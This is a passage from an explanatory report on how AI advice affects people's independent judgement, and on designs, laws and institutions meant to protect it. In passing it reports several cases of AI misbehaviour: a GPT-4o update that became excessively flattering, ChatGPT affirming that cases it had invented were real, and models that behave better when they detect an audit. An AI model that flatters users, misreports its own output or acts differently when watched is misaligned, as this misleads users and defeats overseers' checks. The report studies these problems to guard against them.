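When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its advice, so people still did much better on those questions without the AI. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI's mistakes.

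The forcing designs also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that people rejected more good advice too. Estimates from the table suggest that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. If the same people had an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would choose correctly about 66% of the time with immediate advice and 63% with forcing. These rough estimates illustrate the earlier point that checking a good AI can lower a person's score.

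Later studies are somewhat more favourable. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. Giving them only part of the AI's explanation made them rely less on its wrong suggestions. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. But in the trial of a specially instructed GPT-4, doctors who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

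Unlike a delay or a button, answering first records what people thought before the AI influenced them, an advantage these scores leave out. That record would give a medical association the independent answers it needs to find a model's errors, but only if the doctors really try and the AI doesn't see their answers before giving its own.

### Explanations and citations

When an AI explains why it suggests a diagnosis, a doctor can look for a flaw in the reasoning, but the explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gives the chance to spot flaws as a reason to study how different kinds of explanation affect doctors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explaining an AI's decisions doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust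 in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a design can appear to help without improving anyone's judgement. It tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, including some with written explanations. The designs changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Across the designs, each rise of ten percentage points in how often people accepted right answers came with a fall of about nine points in how often they rejected wrong ones. Because the AI was usually right, this would raise their overall accuracy by about five points. A company that measured only accuracy would call the design a success, even though people were just following the AI more often.

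Citations support human judgement somewhat better than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, perhaps because the answer looked finished. The paper also reports that people get better at spotting flawed claims when a system asks questions that make them reason about the answer.

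A citation only helps if someone follows it and the source supports the claim. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a test in which three commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The tools have probably changed since. Some answers cited cases that don't exist, which a lawyer can discover with a quick search. Others cited real cases that didn't support the claim, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the ruling, working out which parts are binding and checking whether it is still valid. These citations may therefore be more dangerous than invented ones.

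*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which people using AI search tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong. It also describes an experiment in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when they were less accurate. Several trusted the chatbot because its answers "sounded reasonable". Showing the relevant sentence from a source beside each claim would make checking easier, but readers would still have to look for evidence the AI had left out.

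### What friction costs

Designers use the word "friction" for anything that deliberately slows people down. A doctor who asks an AI 40 questions a day and waits 30 seconds for each answer loses 20 minutes. Thinking also takes effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort in many kinds of tasks.

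In *To Trust or to Think*, people found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. With these designs, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who trusted the AI more or wanted to use it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by user preference might therefore pick the one that protects users least against the AI's mistakes.

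A company that earns money from frequent use therefore has reason to remove friction. A rival's chatbot that answers at once will seem better to most customers, since they rarely find out which errors a delay would have helped them catch. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, written by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, acknowledges this conflict as the industry moves towards business models that depend on keeping users. It suggests a market where independent tests and clear labels would help people choose models that challenge them. That would suit people who already want to be challenged, but they may need it least. A hospital could do more by requiring friction for all its doctors, and it has reason to because it pays for their mistakes.

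Karnatak and colleagues propose "calibrated friction", which increases with the risk of relying on an answer. An AI might answer a question about a film immediately, but ask a doctor to open the source before prescribing an unusual combination of drugs. This would save time and keep people from dismissing warnings out of habit. But the AI has to recognise which answers are risky, so its most confident mistakes could get the least friction.

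People can also misread an AI's refusal to answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system for development policy that more than 2,200 professionals have used. When it could search only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions, and users took this to mean it wasn't very good. After its library grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could see a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. An AI that often says "I don't know" may therefore lose its users before they learn that this answer can be useful.

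### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves, including by "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". It notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society as a whole. The constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but not a programming lesson.

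OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that users should be able to trust the assistant to help them "make their own best decisions". It forbids the model to steer people "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by leaving out relevant facts. This guidance deals more directly with slanted answers than with users who stop thinking for themselves.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, although sycophancy was already against the Model Spec. OpenAI later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Small trials with users had looked good, and the company had released the update even though the model's behaviour had seemed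 slightly off to some expert testers.

The constitution's effect on Claude is harder to determine. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution. Claude Opus 4.6, which promoted conspiracy theories when told to, came out afterwards, but Costello and colleagues had no version trained without the constitution to compare it with. A fair test would also have to measure whether users still think for themselves, because they could rely entirely on a model's judgement even if it ended every answer with "but you should decide for yourself".

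### When is reliance justified?

If someone accepts a correct answer, an experiment counts that as appropriate reliance, even if they would have accepted a wrong one just as readily. Karnatak and colleagues want to know whether the person had good grounds for accepting it. They propose three conditions that an AI must meet, in addition to being reasonably accurate:

- Epistemic humility. The AI makes clear where its knowledge ends and what the user should do about it, and doesn't drop the warning when the user asks for reassurance.
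- Epistemic access. The user can find out which evidence supports a claim, why the AI chose that evidence, and how to challenge the answer.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice. The AI doesn't give people's knowledge or questions less weight because of who they are.

A high score on one condition can't make up for failing another. The example given for humility is the case of two American lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. The lawyers should have checked elsewhere, but a warning on the first answer wouldn't have helped much if the chatbot had dropped it when questioned.

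The third condition affects who can use AI as a check on experts. In one test of five models, the same clinical questions got more complete answers when they appeared to come from a doctor than from a patient. For example, a psychiatrist got detailed guidance on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient was told to see a professional. A patient in a town with one doctor can't get a second opinion from a model that gives full answers only to doctors.

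This framework sets a standard but offers no way to measure whether an AI meets it. It also covers only one user and one answer at a time. Every resident of the imaginary town could have good grounds for trusting the model, yet all end up with the same error. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* addresses that problem more. It calls for an AI to be competent, "falsifiable" and epistemically virtuous, meaning truthful, honest about its limits and willing to revise its claims.

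An AI is falsifiable in this sense if people can check how it reached a conclusion and prove it wrong. It should show which evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would change its conclusion. The newspaper editor could then check specific parts of the model's explanation of why the mill closed. But the Google researchers acknowledge that current models often write down plausible reasoning that doesn't match how they reached the answer. An AI's audit trail could therefore convince people without explaining its conclusion.

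They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of human-checked scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries and universities protect from contamination. These would do for a society what the handbook does for the pharmacist. They would be useful for testing models and would give people another source to consult. They would do much less for independent judgement if everyone asked the same AI to read them.

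### Tools that help groups think

Some AI tools are meant to help people reason with each other. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Each person first writes down an opinion. The AI drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticise that statement, and the AI revises it.

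In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in the UK. In a direct comparison, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups also moved closer to agreement. The best statements included the minority's objections while still reflecting the majority's view. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI would do better than a professional mediator.

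The design keeps people involved because they write their own opinions first and can object to the draft. In a group of five, someone whose argument is missing will probably notice. Noticing would be much harder in a national debate with a million contributors, where whoever ran the AI could leave out an argument without most people knowing. The tool also doesn't check facts. If all five members believe the same false claim about immigration, it may produce a well-written statement based on that claim.

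Context notes deal with facts more directly. On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. X began letting AI systems write notes in 2025, but people still rate the notes. In a three-month test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker's AI wrote about 1,600 notes. Raters across the political spectrum rated them higher than human-written notes on the same posts.

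This division of labour is promising because the AI does the slow work of finding sources, while people with different views decide whether the resulting note is useful. But people may find a false note helpful, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they are poor at spotting false claims in fluent AI text. Volunteers may also stop writing notes if an AI always writes one first, and they would then lose practice at the research they need to judge its work. If X also used similar AI models to rate the notes, those models could miss mistakes they shared with the AI that wrote them.

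## What rules and institutions could protect independent judgement?

A law can require every AI company to protect its users' judgement, so that none of them loses customers to competitors by making its product less convenient. Schools and public agencies can also maintain skills that individual users have little reason to pay for.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, Article 50 requires disclosure, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the oversight duties in July 2026. The table is based on that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

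| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and labelling some AI content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Human oversight in listed uses, such as hiring and exams (Article 14) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
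| Human oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Article 14) | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially influence people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A chatbot designed to trick elderly users out of their savings would probably violate Article 5. A model that gave a slanted account of why a town's mill closed probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to show significant harm. Significant harm would also be hard to show for most small shifts in political opinion, even if a model caused millions of them.

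About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Companies may have obeyed the ban, or regulators may have missed violations. Enforcement is split among many national authorities.

Article 50 requires people who professionally publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, such as politics or health, to label it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, text needs no label if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or an editor has exercised real control over it.

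This exemption rewards newspapers for checking their articles, but it also hides how much they rely on AI. Readers who compare articles from two newspapers may not know that the same model wrote both.

Article 14 will require high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since neither training nor a warning was enough in the experiments with Qazi's doctors and with biased writing assistants. A chatbot that answers general questions also usually isn't classed as high-risk, even if a whole town relies on it, so these requirements wouldn't apply.

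The rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces, is stricter. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. If each person caught 30% of the system's errors, the two would catch 51% between them if they worked independently and their errors were unrelated, but still only 30% if they both missed the same ones.

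The EU postponed the oversight duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee a particular level of it.

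### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026 and treat dependence more directly as a problem. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from designing these services to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. It also required reminders that the user was talking to an AI and a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Before the final rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post.

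These measures address emotional dependence more than epistemic dependence. A doctor who asks 40 short questions a day may never reach the two-hour limit but still be unable to check any of the answers. Because China also tells AI companies which values to uphold, its rules may protect users from a company's influence while leaving them exposed to the state's.

### Rules for brain implants

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. It calls for explicit consent and clear information. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

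Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data belonging to Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such protection, at least when a customer knows that a company holds his data.

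Deleting data wouldn't help the imaginary pharmacist whose implant gives him conclusions directly, because his problem is what enters his brain. Chile's protection of brain activity might cover this, but the Emotiv case concerned a headset that only reads signals. According to a recital of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier by giving more control over what people perceive. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and Article 5 still requires significant harm. To protect the pharmacist, a law would also have to limit who can change his implant's software and ensure that he can recognise and reject what it sends him.

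### Does it help to put a human in charge?

Like Article 14, many laws on automated decisions require a human to have the final say. Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

Green also thinks the policies can do harm. An agency can buy a flawed system, have a caseworker approve its recommendations, and assure the public that a human makes every decision. This makes the system seem legitimate without making it any better. If its recommendations then lead to unfair treatment, the caseworker may get the blame instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

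Poland once used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation. They had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the process was objective. These reasons suggest that many clerks would have left errors uncorrected, though the low figure alone doesn't prove that they did, since an excellent algorithm would also need few corrections.

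Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review their justification and evidence and decide whether to approve the proposal. This seems better than assuming that oversight works, though the reviewers must be able to judge the evidence.

A defender of human oversight could reply that clerks who had no time and feared their supervisors never had a fair chance. Proper oversight would require four things:

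- Time. A caseworker who handles 120 cases in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including the paperwork.
- Authority. Overseers can reject a recommendation without having to justify themselves more than if they had accepted it.
- Training. Overseers know the subject well enough to judge a case without the AI, and know where the AI tends to fail.
- Measured rates of caught errors. The agency knows how often its overseers catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

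The AI Act partly meets these conditions. Organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors these overseers catch.

Some airport X-ray machines occasionally add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then record whether the screener notices it. A hospital could similarly plant errors in an AI's advice, as long as it revealed each one before anyone acted on it. If one in 50 recommendations contained a planted error, a doctor who saw 200 recommendations a week would see about 100 planted errors in six months, enough to estimate the doctor's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The immediate feedback might also improve the catch rate, as feedback and incentives did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. But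 planted errors may be easier to spot than an AI's own, so the measured rate could be too high.

If the results were poor, the agency could give its overseers more time or stop using the system. If the AI was so accurate that its overseers made the results worse, the agency could also automate the decision openly and look for errors in other ways, such as appeals.

### Institutions that keep checks alive

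These rules mostly govern individual AI systems. Protecting a society's ability to find errors also requires people with the right skills and sources that don't depend on the same AI. Yang and colleagues propose institutional reform as one remedy. They argue that humanity's ability to handle AI and other risks may depend on how well its institutions keep working, so it may be critical to act before that ability declines.

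*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI safety more broadly. The document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sets research priorities, not policy. This edition makes societal resilience a separate priority because growing misuse and malfunctions show that efforts to prevent harm aren't enough. For independent judgement, resilience would mean that people can still discover an error after a model has spread it.

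Five proposals could help protect independent judgement. None requires making AI worse, unlike the accuracy cap that Acemoglu and colleagues derived from their economic model.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Experienced people lose their skills | Employers, and partly their customers |
| Teaching and examining without AI | Newcomers never acquire the skills | Schools, universities and professional bodies |
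| Funding for research, archives and journalism | Too few sources are independent of AI | Taxpayers, donors or a levy on AI companies |
| Several models in public bodies | One model's errors spread through a whole service | The public bodies |
| Outside audits of AI answers | Nobody notices slanted or wrong answers | AI companies, regulators or charities |

### Practice without automation

Aviation offers the best precedent. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Its rules also require simulator training in skills such as manual slow flight and stall recovery. But in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. A rule that only encourages practice is hard to evaluate if nobody records how much people practise.

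Which skills people practise also matters. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of doctors, practising physical examinations may not be enough, and they should also practise diagnosing without AI. But the experiment didn't compare pilots under different practice rules, so it can't show whether those rules work.

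Practising without AI can also harm patients, because if AI helps a clinic find more growths, doctors will miss some of them on the days when it is off. Occasional days without AI may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills if the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres was a real loss of skill. A trial could randomly assign clinics different amounts of practice without AI and compare their doctors' skills a year later.

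### Teaching and examining without AI

Experiments such as Bastani's provide better evidence for teaching without AI, at least in the short term. Schools needn't ban every AI tool, since a chatbot that only gave hints did no detectable harm in Bastani's experiment. But they need to know what students can do alone, and unsupervised tests no longer show this reliably.

Supervised exams take staff time. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, not counting preparation and marking. Professional bodies could limit this time by examining only the skills that people need to catch an AI's errors, such as noticing a dangerous drug combination without being prompted.

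Schools can also teach checking directly. In a study that Sam Wineburg and colleagues published in 2022, high-school students learned to investigate an unfamiliar website by leaving it and reading what other sources said about it. After six 50-minute lessons, the 271 students became better at judging online sources than 228 similar students in ordinary classes. The researchers didn't assign students randomly, but the study is still one of the few classroom tests of a skill close to the one the imaginary town needs. Checking other sources works less well if they come from the same AI as the website.

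### Paying for sources that AI didn't write

Someone has to collect new evidence for people to check an AI against. Archives preserve old knowledge, but finding out what the town council decided last week takes research or journalism. Chatbots, however, may reduce the income of the publishers whose work they summarise.

Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that when American local newspapers closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points. This is probably because lenders trusted local officials less when no reporters were watching them. Newspapers often close in places that are already struggling, though the researchers tried to account for this by comparing similar areas.

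These results show that losing a newspaper can do harm, not that a subsidy would bring the benefits back. Public money can also give a government influence over the journalists who should be checking it. An independent body could award the funds under fixed rules. Still, the subsidy would do little for independent judgement if everyone read the resulting articles only in one chatbot's summary.

### More than one model

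A public agency could also ask two models the same question and send their disagreements to a person, but this would miss any mistake that both models make in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

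Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, including five that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to three of these five, they disagree on 12 questions. A person who investigated those 12 could find seven of each model's ten errors. The other three wrong answers would seem more reliable than before, because both models gave them.

A second model would probably cost little compared with the staff needed to investigate when the two models disagree. A government could test whether a second model helps by giving some offices one model and others two, then counting the errors that reached the public. It should choose models that fail in different ways, since models sold under different brands may make nearly identical errors. Agencies would also need staff who could resolve a disagreement without asking a third model.

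### Auditing what models tell people

Outside audits can look for errors that individual users miss. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The assistants have changed since then, and the broadcasters aren't entirely neutral because they compete with AI for audiences. But the audit shows that outsiders can compare the same assistants across many countries and languages.

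The EU already requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for yearly independent audits of how they manage certain risks, including those to public debate and elections. Under the Omnibus, AI systems built into these services go through this process first. For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can also demand access and explanations, and appoint outside experts. If the office has enough staff, these powers could help investigators find a slant that no single user could see.

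Bengio and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, so even their own staff may struggle to verify the checks. They also note that some models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better during an audit than with the public. Auditors could reduce this second problem by sampling answers from real conversations, but those conversations include people's medical worries and political opinions. Users would have to consent, and those who agreed might ask different questions from those who refused.

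Audits of answers also can't show whether people have stopped thinking for themselves. For effects on mental health, Bengio and colleagues suggest real-world trials with gradual releases, as with new medicines. A company could test effects on independent judgement in a similar way, by giving an update to randomly chosen, consenting users and later testing how well they detect errors without its help. The company would probably have to pay for the trial, but an outside body should choose the test and publish the results, since the company may not want to reveal that a popular update made users worse at detecting errors.
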